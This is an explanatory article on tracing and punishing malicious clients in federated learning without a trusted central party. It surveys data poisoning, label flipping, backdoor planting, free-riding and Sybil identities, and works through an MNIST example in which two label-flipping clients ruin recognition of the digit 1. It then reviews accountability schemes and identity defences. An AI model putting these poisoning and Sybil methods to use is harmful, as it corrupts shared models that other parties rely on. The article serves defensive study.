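# Accountability for Malicious Clients in Federated Learning Without a Central Trust Authority

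## Federated learning and what a malicious client can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a coordinating server, which combines the updates into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are good training data but often too private to upload. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the early products, along with proposals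 for mining health records and discovering drugs, where the clients would be whole organisations.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to trust each client to train honestly. If the shared model is damaged, somebody has to work out which client damaged it, but the participants may not trust the server, or any other single party, to do this. The problem of accountability is whether the damage can still be traced to the right client.

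### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then trains the model on its own examples using stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It draws a small random batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's answers are, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The client then sends back its update, which is the parameters it ended up with minus the ones it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and starts the next round.

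The average gives more weight to clients with more data. Write $w_t$ for the shared model at round $t$, $\Delta_{k,t}$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total across the clients in the round. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t}$$

This rule is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If ten clients hold 600 examples each, each client's update has a weight of one tenth. If one client's update raises a parameter by 1 and the other nine leave it unchanged, the parameter rises by 0.1 in the shared model.

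The formula includes no check that $\Delta_{k,t}$ came from training. The server cannot verify the weight either, because it never sees the examples it would need to count. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that a client can inflate $n_k$ by generating more data or cloning what it has.

### Why honest updates differ

Bad updates are harder to spot because good ones mostly don't look alike, since the clients' datasets differ. Such data is called non-IID, meaning that the examples on different clients are not independent draws from one common distribution. Each client has its own average error $F_k(w)$, and the goal of training is to minimise the weighted average $f(w)$ of these errors. With IID data, $F_k$ is on average equal to $f$. With non-IID data, McMahan and colleagues allow $F_k$ to be an arbitrarily bad approximation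 to $f$, so a client that follows the protocol may still push the model in an unhelpful direction.

They tested how much this matters on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They sorted 60,000 training images by digit, split them into 200 shards of 300, and gave two shards to each of 100 clients, so most clients had images of only two digits. A small neural network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with 20 rounds on shuffled data with the same settings. The experiment was meant to show that averaging still works on such uneven data, and it did, but the honest clients' updates conflicted for much of the training.

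Clients' data can differ in several ways, which Avent and colleagues sort by what varies. For example, people slant their letters differently when writing the same words. Kangaroos appear in photos taken by Australians and zoo visitors but rarely in anyone else's. Parked cars are covered in snow in some places and not in others. Some clients have far more data than others. The same input can also carry different labels on different clients, as when two people disagree about whether a sentence sounds cheerful, and this makes malicious clients harder to identify. A handwritten 1 with a long upstroke, common in parts of Europe, can pass for a 7 elsewhere. A client that labels such images in its own way is honest, but its update may resemble one from a client that mislabels them on purpose.

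An update alone reveals little about whether a client is honest. Suppose a client holds only examples of the digit 3. A model that answers "3" to everything would score perfectly on that client's data, so the client's honest update moves the shared model toward doing the same, which looks like sabotage when judged alone. Updates also depend on which batches the client randomly draws, so the same client with the same data will not send the same update twice.

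### What a malicious client can do

Data poisoning looks like the mildest attack because the client runs the server's program exactly as instructed, but on false data. Its simplest form is label flipping, in which the client gives examples the wrong labels, such as labeling images of one digit as another. Checking the client's arithmetic would not reveal the attack, because every step after the choice of data is correct.

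A client can also skip the training and write its update directly. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes such updates as ones that need not correspond to any real local dataset. The client can design the update to have a precise effect, or multiply it by a large factor so that it outweighs the others. Distributed-systems researchers call a participant that may send anything, as this client can, Byzantine. Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of Byzantine behavior, since false data does harm only by changing the update. They conjecture that manipulating the update directly is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no proof.

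Either route can be used for an untargeted attack, which tries to make the model worse in general, or a targeted one, which changes its answers on a few inputs and leaves the rest alone. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, a hidden rule that the attacker can trigger later. In an example from a survey by Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. Once the model has learned this association, anyone can make it classify a green car as a bird by adding the mark to the photo. Some backdoors need no mark and make the model classify all green cars as birds. Accuracy on everything else stays high, so the backdoor doesn't show up in the usual test scores. The survey also cites an experiment in which attackers controlling 10% of the devices planted a backdoor using updates that looked much like ordinary ones, even though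 the server was running anomaly detectors.

Some clients, called free-riders, do not try to damage the model but want the finished version without doing the training. A free-rider might return the model unchanged, or add a little noise so that it appears to have trained. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) treats free-riding separately from poisoning. Free-riding also requires different proof, because an accuser has to show that the client did not do the work.

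A single party may also control several clients, and each of these identities is called a Sybil. In a system that averages over participants, each extra identity gives that party more influence over the result. Encrypting and authenticating the connection does not prevent this because, according to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, channel security cannot stop a malicious client that has logged in properly.

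Researchers disagree about how much harm these attacks do in practice. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work finding that mislabelled data can be largely ineffective in federated training, because averaging dilutes it. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran well-known attacks under more realistic conditions and found that several lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. They argue that much of the earlier literature assumes the attacker controls too many clients. For example, if the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker who needs a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients in a round would have to control 71 of the 100.

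That seems a good reason to distrust headline success rates, but a weaker reason to worry less about attacks. Random selection protects a network of millions of phones much better than a consortium of a dozen hospitals, where most members take part in every round. The platforms are not well defended either. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms list no security guarantee against poisoning.

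### Secure aggregation and what it hides

The server in the basic scheme sees every client's update, which can reveal a good deal about the client's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word someone will type. Such a model commonly has a parameter for each word in its vocabulary that changes only if the user has typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the user's recent words.

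But the server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is cryptography that lets it learn the sum and nothing else about the individual terms. In the simplest version, each pair of clients $u$ and $v$ secretly agrees on a random mask, which one adds and the other subtracts, so that $p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$. Client $u$, whose real update is $x_u$, sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_v p_{u,v} \pmod R$$

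where $R$ is a number large enough to hold the total. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 4, and $R$ is 100. The first and second agree on the mask 20, the first and third on 61, the second and third on 7, and in each pair the earlier client adds and the later one subtracts. They send 84, 92 and 36. Each of these numbers looks random to the server. Their sum is 212, which leaves 12 after removing the hundreds, and 12 is the true total. The full protocol adds machinery for clients that drop out halfway, and it tolerates the loss of up to a third of them.

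With the next-word model, the server then learns that one or more users typed a given word, but not which users. It likewise cannot tell which client pushed the model towards a false answer, because the masks that protect honest clients from a prying server protect an attacker equally well. The poisoned update is included in the sum, and any client in the round could have submitted it. Bonawitz and colleagues were guarding against a dishonest server, and all their threat models assume that users follow the protocol honestly.

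Some attack papers assume secure aggregation and conclude that the server could never catch a malicious client. Chen and colleagues object that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed (five of the nine in their table) do not use it. Three of those five, however, offer other cryptographic tools that can also hide individual updates. Hiding updates does conflict with catching malicious clients, but whether a system faces this conflict depends partly on its designers' choices.

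Other evidence is lost even without cryptography. McMahan and colleagues thought updates should be discarded once the server had applied them. They also noted that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could submit them through an anonymising network such as Tor. These are sensible privacy measures, but an investigator who arrives a month later may find neither the update nor a record of who sent it.

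### The digit example

A small experiment by Fung and colleagues illustrates the problem. It dates from 2018 and uses a very simple model, so it is of historical interest and is not a guide to the risk in a modern system. It is a useful example because we know which clients are malicious.

Ten honest clients train a digit classifier on MNIST, each holding all the images of a different digit. Training runs for 3,000 rounds, and in each round every client computes an update from 50 randomly drawn images. The experimenters add one or two malicious clients, which train normally but on images of 1s labelled as 7s. When there are two, they are Sybils controlled by the same adversary.

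| | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the final model reads as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on all other digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Two attackers among twelve clients are enough to stop the shared model from recognizing the digit 1. Nine of the ten honest clients have no 1s in their training data, so their updates do almost nothing to teach the model that digit. That leaves one honest client to counter the two attackers on images of 1s.

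A rough calculation fits these results. The classifier gives each image a probability for every digit, and training pushes those probabilities towards the proportions in which similar images are labelled. With one honest client and $m$ attackers of equal weight, an image of a 1 should end up with a probability near $1/(1+m)$ for "1" and $m/(1+m)$ for "7". With one attacker, the two digits tie, and small details of the handwriting determine how each image is classified. With two attackers, the probability of "7" rises to two thirds, and because the model outputs the most likely digit, it classifies nearly every 1 as a 7. By the same reasoning, a single attacker that claimed twice as many examples as it had could have the same effect as two, because the averaging formula would double its weight.

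The damage is also hard to notice, because accuracy on the other nine digits falls by only 1.4 points, which could easily be blamed on chance or a bad setting.

Fung and colleagues used the case to motivate a defence called FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. They assumed an honest server that can read every update. The following sections apply each accountability method to the same twelve clients, often without assuming such a server.

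Once the model starts reading 1s as 7s, the client that holds the real 1s can accuse the two attackers of lying, but they can make the same accusation against it, and they outnumber it. A vote among the clients that hold images of 1s would convict the only honest one. *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Tariq, Serhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the accountability challenge as one of auditing the data behind each client's model, the clients' models, and the global model built from them. But the data are private, the updates may be masked or already deleted, and the global model does not record which client contributed what. It is therefore unclear who could prove that these two clients were responsible, or to whom.

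## What accountability requires, and what a trust authority does

Researchers do not agree on what accountability means. Grant and Keohane, writing about relations between states, define it as the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) quotes that definition but prefers one based on punishment alone. Under this second definition, someone is accountable with respect to a policy if, whenever they violate it, there is some positive probability that they are, or could be, punished. Nobody has to identify the violator. If all twelve clients in the digit example lost their payment whenever the shared model failed a test on 1s, the two attackers would count as accountable, even though the ten honest clients would be punished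 too.

Collective punishment may deter some attackers, but it does not identify the client that did the damage. In distributed systems research, accountability has a stricter definition that rules out punishing the innocent.

### Completeness and accuracy

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is a system in which computers run by different organisations use signed logs to check one another's behaviour. A computer, or node, is correct if it follows its protocol and faulty otherwise. In an ideal system, every correct node would expose every faulty one (completeness), and no correct node would ever expose another correct node (accuracy).

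No real system can do quite that much, because an observer can't tell whether an unresponsive node is ignoring a message or the network is slow. PeerReview therefore treats a node as exposed when somebody holds proof of its misbehaviour, and as suspected when it has left a message unacknowledged. The suspicion ends as soon as the node responds.

A fault must also affect something that a correct node can see, though no single node has to see all of it. Suppose a node has 10 units of storage to lend, and it grants 8 units to one borrower and 5 to another at the same time. Each grant looks fine to the borrower who receives it. The two borrowers have proof of the fault only when they compare their grants, because no correct node could have issued both.

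Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel had earlier formalized this in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*. A node's history is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and it is valid if the prescribed program could have produced those outputs from those inputs. Let $\varphi(m)$ be the history that led the node to send message $m$. The node is detectably faulty if $m$ is observable, meaning that it affects a correct node directly or through others, and either $\varphi(m)$ is not valid or the node also sent an observable message $m'$ such that neither $\varphi(m)$ nor $\varphi(m')$ is a continuation of the other. The storage node meets one of these conditions because it must either disclose that it lent 13 units, which makes its history invalid, or give two inconsistent histories.

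The two guarantees then become:

- **Completeness.** Every correct node eventually suspects, for good, any node that never acknowledges a correct node's message. If a node is detectably faulty, every correct node eventually exposes, or suspects for good, some faulty accomplice in the fault.
- **Accuracy.** No correct node ever exposes a correct node or suspects one forever.

An accomplice here is a node that the faulty message affected, for instance one that passed its effects along. Completeness therefore guarantees only that some guilty node will be caught, and the original offender may escape. For exposure, accuracy amounts to non-frameability, the guarantee that nobody can make an honest participant appear guilty.

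### Verdicts and causes

Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, base their definition on a judge who states verdicts about who misbehaved. A protocol provides accountability for a goal if the judge blames misbehaving parties when the goal fails and does not blame anyone falsely. They had in mind voting, auctions and contract-signing, where people depend on a notary or an authority that might itself cheat. The judge can therefore blame the party in charge, which in federated learning is the server.

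PeerReview starts from a broken rule. One can also start from a failed goal and look for whoever made it fail, as Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, do. On their definition, a group of parties caused a violation if three conditions hold:

1. The violation happened, and the members of the group did deviate from the protocol.
2. The violation would still have happened if every other deviating party had behaved honestly.
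3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

In the digit example, whether the attackers are joint or separate causes depends on the accuracy goal. Suppose the protocol requires true labels, and the goal is for the final model to classify at least half of all 1s correctly. It classifies none of them correctly with both attackers and 60.7% with one. Neither attacker defeats the goal alone, so the two are a joint cause. If the goal is 90%, one attacker is enough to defeat it, so each is a cause on its own.

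Even that conclusion depends on what the second attacker is assumed to do instead of attacking. The 60.7% comes from a run in which it was absent. If it had taken part and labelled its 1s correctly, two honest clients would have outweighed one attacker, and the model would probably have passed. Künnemann and colleagues report that the literature on causation has no agreed way to choose between such alternatives.

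### Verifiability, traceability, anomaly detection and robustness

Verifiability, one of several properties that are easy to mistake for accountability, means that people can tell whether a goal was met. Kuesters and colleagues prove that it is a restricted form of accountability. In the digit example, anyone with a hundred labelled images of 1s can verify that the shared model misclassifies them. This is easier than identifying the client responsible, which the failed test doesn't do.

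Traceability links each action to the party that took it. Künnemann and colleagues describe a hospital system that lets doctors open the records of other doctors' patients, since an emergency may require it, but logs every signed request. The log makes the requests traceable, and the doctors are accountable because anyone reading it can apply a rule about which requests are improper. A server that stored every update with its sender's signature would have a similar log, but it would still need a rule for telling a bad update from an unusual one.

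Anomaly detection tries to do without the rule by looking for whatever is unusual. Haeberlen and colleagues contrast PeerReview with intrusion detection systems, many of which rely on heuristics and have to trade false alarms against missed attacks. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) simulated 300 robot-facility accidents that no participant had caused. A statistical anomaly detector wrongly flagged a culprit every time, because one message is always the most anomalous. The simulation involved robots rather than clients training a model, but the same problem arises in federated learning. When ten honest clients each hold a different digit, one of them will always look the most unusual.

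Robustness means that the model comes out well despite the attack. CafCor, a training method that Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) present in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, shows how far one can get without naming anybody. It assumes that at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and that the server does not know which. Write $\mathcal{L}_H$ for the average error over the honest clients' data and $\mathcal{L}_*$ for its lowest achievable value. A method is robust if the model $\hat\theta$ that it produces satisfies

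$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) - \mathcal{L}_*\right] \le \varrho$$

for some tolerance $\varrho$. The condition concerns only the quality of the model. It could hold even if nobody ever learned who the attackers were.

In CafCor, each honest client caps the size of its gradient (the direction in which training would move the parameters) and adds two kinds of random noise. One kind cancels between pairs of clients, like the masks in secure aggregation, and the other does not. The client then sends the server a running average of these noisy gradients. The server gives every client a weight of 1 and finds the direction in which the submissions vary most. It reduces each client's weight according to how far its submission is from the average in that direction, with the farthest client's weight dropping to zero. It repeats these steps until the total weight falls below $n - 2f$,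 then keeps the average from the pass in which that variation was smallest.

Those weights don't reliably identify the attackers. With twelve clients and two attackers, the filter runs until the total weight is below 8, so it removes more than four clients' worth of weight. At most two clients' worth can belong to attackers, so more than half of the removed weight belongs to honest clients. That may be acceptable for computing a good average, but it would be a very poor way to decide which clients are guilty.

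The method also requires more trust than its title suggests. The "untrusted" server may snoop, and malicious clients may pass it their secrets, but the method assumes it follows the protocol. The proofs assume a limit on how much honest clients' gradients differ. In the digit example that limit would have to be loose, so the guarantee would probably be weak.

Accountability can work even when too many machines are faulty for other protections to work. Running copies of a service on several machines, the classic way to mask arbitrary faults, requires at least $3f+1$ machines to withstand $f$ faulty ones. Detection requires only $f+1$, according to *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, because a single correct machine can find the evidence, even if 90% of the others are faulty. But detection comes after the harm, which is tolerable for freeloading but no help when the fault has deleted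 every copy of a document.

### Where checkable rules run out

Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview cannot detect some faults from a node's messages alone. They give the example of a weather station that claims a storm is blowing on a nearly calm day. To catch the false reading, somebody would need outside information, such as a satellite image or measurements from other stations in the area.

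A client that trains on 1s labelled as 7s is in the same position as the weather station. Its false labels count as inputs, and it processes them as prescribed, so its history is valid and it is not detectably faulty. If the protocol consists only of the training program, the client is correct, and the accuracy guarantee protects it from exposure just as it protects an honest client. Comparing clients that hold 1s helps little, because two of the three mislabel them.

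PeerReview also misses faults that no correct node observes. In the storage example, a borrower must return what it holds before asking for more. It might break that rule, and the lender might grant the request and not report it. Haeberlen and colleagues see little practical loss in this, since the faulty nodes still behave correctly from the correct nodes' point of view. That argument is less reassuring in federated learning. Two attackers can agree on their false labels in a conversation that no honest client sees, and the honest clients can observe only the result, a model that cannot recognize a 1.

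A participant can also defeat the purpose of a protocol while obeying it. Haeberlen and colleagues imagine a cooperative storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. A freeloader who declares zero breaks no rule if the protocol allows that answer, but if the protocol sets a minimum, refusing to provide it becomes a fault that others can expose.

A rule that labels must be true could not be enforced the way the storage rule is. Other nodes can find out whether a node is storing their data, but they aren't allowed to see a client's images, so they can't check whether a handwritten mark labeled 1 is really a 1. Some rules about updates are easy to check, such as a cap on their size or a ban on sending two different updates in the same round. These would stop a client from multiplying its update by a thousand, but a client that flips labels can obey all of them.

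### The honest hospital with rare data

Suppose the clients are hospitals training a model to read scans. One is a referral centre for a rare disease that looks much like a common one. It often labels a scan as the rare disease when the other hospitals would label it as the common one, and it is right. Its updates conflict with the other hospitals' updates and may make the model do worse on those hospitals' tests.

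To an outsider, this hospital and a label-flipping attacker can look the same. Both ran the prescribed program on data that nobody else has, and both used labels that the others dispute. If the evidence is identical, any method that relies only on this evidence must return the same verdict for both. It must therefore either convict the honest hospital, which violates accuracy, or let the attacker go.

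The argument applies only when the attackers and the hospital would leave the same evidence. Two attackers working together may leave signs that a lone hospital would not, such as updates that are too similar to each other. But an attacker who knows what investigators look for has a strong incentive to imitate the hospital.

Du and Chen prove a general result of this kind. Their system, Audita, investigates accidents among AI agents and robots using a sealed record of signed messages. It separates causing harm from being culpable for it, and grades causal responsibility from 0 to 1. For example, if either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident, the sender of each command receives ½. To be culpable, a participant must also have breached a duty that the operators registered in advance, and its own signed messages must show the breach. Du and Chen present their result as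 generalising PeerReview's accuracy guarantee from breaches of a protocol to degrees of responsibility.

Audita's separation of causation from culpability withstood a simulated attack meant to frame an innocent participant. In 600 incidents, an insider with a valid key made the victim a real cause of the harm, for instance by issuing a harmful command only if the victim had sent a certain message. The victim's causal grade rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found the victim culpable.

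Du and Chen also prove that protecting the innocent this way has a drawback. The record can establish that a participant did its duty, but whenever participants can make honest mistakes, no standard based on the record alone can both clear everyone who did their duty and convict everyone whose wrong output caused the harm. If a client's registered duty is to run the program on its own data, a client that flips labels has done that duty, so the worst Audita could find is that it was involved. Even that finding would be hard to obtain, because Audita confirms causes by re-running events with the suspected cause removed, and re-running federated training would require the other clients' private data. Du and Chen did not test Audita on federated learning, and they acknowledge that their quantitative evidence comes from simulations.

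### The five jobs of a trust authority

The obvious remedy is to let somebody, such as a trust authority, look at the scans. But the term "trust authority" covers five jobs that require different kinds of trust.

| Job | How a dishonest holder could abuse it | Who does it in PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting clients | Let one attacker in under twenty names | Whoever issues identity certificates |
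| Keeping the record | Delete an update, or show different clients different records | Each node, for itself |
| Inspecting updates | Overlook a friend's fault, or extract private data | Other nodes, assigned as witnesses |
| Judging | Convict an honest client | Any node that rechecks the evidence |
| Punishing | Exclude a client without a verdict | Each node, by refusing to deal with the culprit |

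In ordinary federated learning, the server does most of these jobs, if anyone does. PeerReview shows that different parties can do them. Haeberlen and colleagues first describe a simplified version, FullReview, in which one trusted party relays every message so that all correct nodes see the same messages in the same order. That party only helps keep the record, and every node inspects and judges for itself. The full system also removes the relay.

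Admission is harder to hand over to the participants. PeerReview needs each node to have one key tied to one identity, and *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* suggests a certification authority for this. CafCor relies on a public-key infrastructure, which establishes whose key is whose, so that clients can agree on their shared noise in private. If nodes run different programs, PeerReview also needs a trusted source for the rules, from which nodes can get reference copies of each other's software.

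The source of the rules can determine the verdict. When Du and Chen kept the facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the registered duties, the culpability finding flipped in 69.8% of cases.

Inspection differs from the other jobs because even an honest inspector can do harm by leaking private data. A judge who reads only published evidence needs to be fair, but an inspector who examines hospital scans also has to keep them secret. A hospital might accept a rival as a judge and still refuse to show it patient data.

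### The case that somebody must be trusted

These limits suggest an argument that accountability is impossible without a trust authority, at least for harm done through private data:

1. Accountability needs evidence that convicts the guilty and cannot convict the honest.
2. Such evidence needs a rule that others can check.
3. A client that does harm through its private data breaks no rule that an outsider can check.
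4. So somebody must be trusted to look at the data or to judge without looking.

Requiring evidence that can never convict an honest client may be too strict. Courts convict on less, and leaving a client out of the next round is much milder than a court's sentence. Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition requires only some chance of punishment, which may be enough to deter misconduct. The tolerable amount of error presumably depends on the penalty. A hospital wrongly left out of one round loses little, but one that wrongly loses a large deposit and its reputation has a serious complaint.

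Convincing evidence may not have to come from a broken rule. If two clients that claim to be strangers send nearly the same update for hundreds of rounds, most people would want an explanation, whether or not the protocol forbids it. Investigators might also show that the model stops misreading 1s when they remove two clients' contributions. But such evidence shows only similarity or influence, which honest clients can also have.

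Cryptography lets an outsider check some rules about private data without seeing the data. A client can commit to a dataset before training, so that it cannot swap the data later. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Künnemann and colleagues list both among the tools that protocol designers use to make cheating leave traces. But a claim such as "this image really shows a 1" is hard to write as a statement that a program can prove, because its truth depends on something outside the computer.

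Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion calls for trust in somebody, but not necessarily in a single authority. Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, grant that security protocols achieve little without trusting at least some participants, but they want that trust to be open to examination. Anyone can recompute a verdict that follows from public evidence, and Künnemann and colleagues conclude that the judge is then simply the observer, not a third party. PeerReview works if, for each node, either the node or at least one of its witnesses is correct, and nobody has to know which. A committee could similarly share the power to decide. It is less clear that sharing helps with inspection, since each additional person who sees a hospital's scans could leak them.

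## Who is held to account: identity and false identities

A verdict against a client applies to the name it uses, which in most of these systems is a cryptographic key. PeerReview's proofs show that whoever holds a certain key broke the rules. If the holder can quickly make another key, excluding the old one doesn't keep the holder out. If the two attackers in the digit example were exposed at round 500, they could rejoin at round 501 as new clients with clean records.

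An attacker can use new identities one after another to escape blame, or many at once to outnumber the honest clients. In both cases, the other participants need a way to tell whether two keys belong to the same party.

### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack*, the paper that named the attack, Douceur (2002) distinguishes an entity, such as a computer, from the identities it presents to others. He argues that without a central authority, strangers on a network cannot in practice establish that two identities belong to different entities. Public-key cryptography makes an identity hard to forge and easy to recognise later, but it does not show whether another identity belongs to the same entity.

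His model is kind to the defenders. Every honest message reaches everyone within a bounded time, and attackers can neither jam the network nor break the cryptography. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An entity can learn about others from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from what other entities tell it.
2. Without the agency, it must either accept only the identities it has tested or also accept those that already accepted identities vouch for.
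3. The only direct test that can show two identities to be distinct is a task too large for one entity, so every such test assumes a limit on the attacker's computing power, storage or bandwidth.
4. These tests work only if all entities have nearly equal resources and everyone tests everyone at the same time. Vouching works only if the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty entities.
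5. A large system cannot meet those conditions.

Four short lemmas support step 4. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest entity can pass the test under $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ names, because the test has to be easy enough for that weakest entity. If the honest clients are phones, an attacker with a thousand times a phone's computing power can pose as a thousand phones. In the digit example, $\rho = 2$ is enough.

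It is even more important to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can pass one test, free its machine, and pass the next under another name, without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking each identity for random excerpts of the data it was told to hold. But these tests fill most of every honest client's disk.

Vouching has a similar weakness. If a new client needs $q$ others to vouch for it, $q$ attackers can admit any number of invented clients, and so can a smaller group with enough computing power to pass as $q$. Even one weak attacker can gain an extra identity if the honest clients do not coordinate when they run their tests. Suppose ten honest clients accept anyone whom five of them vouch for. The attacker passes the tests of five clients on Monday under one name and those of the other five on Tuesday under another,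 and all ten then accept both names.

Extra identities also weaken every defence that assumes a limited share of bad clients. If a defence tolerates a fraction $\varphi$ of faulty identities and each attacker can hold $g$ of them, it tolerates only a fraction $\varphi/g$ of faulty entities. A tolerance of one third falls to one sixth when every attacker has two identities.

Step 5 is an engineering judgement that Douceur asserts without proof. A dozen data centres with identical machines might come close to his conditions, but in so small a group one extra identity can decide the outcome.

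A system can also rely on a central authority implicitly. One that names computers by their internet addresses relies on the body that allocates addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware relies on the manufacturer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with showing that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that he gives no method for ensuring that each entity has only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person.

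### Why free names make newcomers suspect

If anyone can start again under a new name, participants have good reason to suspect every newcomer of being a returning offender. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed the losses this suspicion causes in a repeated game. Players meet in random pairs each period. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who cheat get nothing, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the players. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

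When names are fixed, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous period. When names are free, a cheat simply takes a new one. Cooperation can survive if newcomers pay dues, meaning that they cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them. The dues have to be just high enough that starting again costs more than cheating gains. The average payoff per period then falls from 1 to about

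$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time, and everyone's average payoff falls by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium gives a significantly higher average payoff. Distrusting newcomers only when somebody cheated in the previous period would make little difference in a large group, because somebody nearly always cheats, if only by accident.

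A federated learning system might require newcomers to do several rounds of unpaid work, or give their first updates little weight. An honest hospital that joins late would be treated the same way. This seems especially unfortunate if the hospital holds rare data, since the model would be slow to learn from the client whose data would improve it most.

The dues also deter only players who want to do well in the game. Friedman and Resnick treat malicious players, who enjoy the harm itself, as a small fixed share of the population. An attacker who wants the model to misread 1s may be willing to accept the dues.

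Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person one certificate for each setting, such as an auction site, and signs it without seeing the identifier inside, as if signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary knows that a person has a certificate but not which one. This protects privacy, but the intermediary is still a registrar that must know who is applying.

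### Substitutes for a central registrar

Other designs share out the registrar's work or replace it with a payment.

| Admission method | Who is trusted | What a second identity costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several certificate issuers | Every issuer, and whatever they use to compare records | An application to another issuer, if they do not compare records |
| Self-sovereign credentials | The issuer of the credential | Nothing for a new identifier, but a new credential requires deceiving or corrupting the issuer |
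| Consortium membership | Whoever approves new members | An institution that the members will accept as separate |
| Locked stake | The ledger that holds the money, and whoever decides when to take it | Another deposit |

*Personhood credentials* (2024) points out that if a single issuer gives each person one credential, anyone who objects to its methods must accept them or stay out. Having several issuers avoids this monopoly, but if they keep separate records, an attacker can get a credential from each. One careless issuer can also weaken the whole system, however careful the others are. Friedman and Resnick recognized that rival issuers would have to share information about who already had an identifier. In *CanDID*, by Maram, Malvai and colleagues, committee members jointly compute a unique value from an applicant's personal details, which stay hidden from each member, and check it against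 the values already issued. This requires trusting enough of the committee instead of a single registrar.

Self-sovereign identity gives participants control over their keys, but it does not remove the registrar. Each participant creates its own identifier from a key pair, keeps its own credentials, and chooses who sees them. Anyone can create a thousand identifiers, so the protection against Sybils comes from the credential, an issuer's signed claim about the identifier.

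When participants lock a stake, nobody needs to know who they are. *FLAI Protocol* (2026) uses deposits or proofs of resources to discourage Sybils. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) offers a proof that splitting into several identities is never profitable. Each identity earns a base reward, and the rest of the reward depends on the combined update, so splitting gains only extra base rewards. Those gains disappear if the minimum deposit is at least the base reward and each identity also pays a registration cost.

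But the proof counts the whole deposit as spent, while an attacker that gets its deposit back loses only the use of the money for a while. The proof also assumes that the attacker participates to earn the reward, but a poisoner may have a different goal.

### What an entry price buys

Suppose each client in the digit example must pay a non-refundable $100 fee to join. Two false clients are enough to ruin the model's recognition of the digit 1, so the attack costs $200, while the ten honest clients pay $1,000 in total. A $10,000 fee would raise the cost of the attack to $20,000, but the honest clients would then pay $100,000.

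The same price per name makes the attack more expensive in a large federation. Suppose 10,000 honest clients take part and 1,000 of them hold 1s. By the earlier rough calculation, false clients of equal weight must outnumber those 1,000, so the attacker needs 1,001 names, which cost $100,100. The price must be combined with a cap on each client's weight, because otherwise the attacker could buy one name and claim a thousand times as much data.

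*Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) makes mass entry even more expensive by raising the price when many identities join in a short time. If the first newcomer paid $100, the second $200 and so on, 1,001 identities would cost about $50 million. Two would cost only $300, so the rising price hardly helps the original twelve clients. An attacker could also add identities slowly. *SybilControl* (2012) addresses this gradual accumulation by making every node keep solving computational puzzles to stay in. According to *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020), the drawback is that honest participants must keep solving puzzles even when nobody is attacking.

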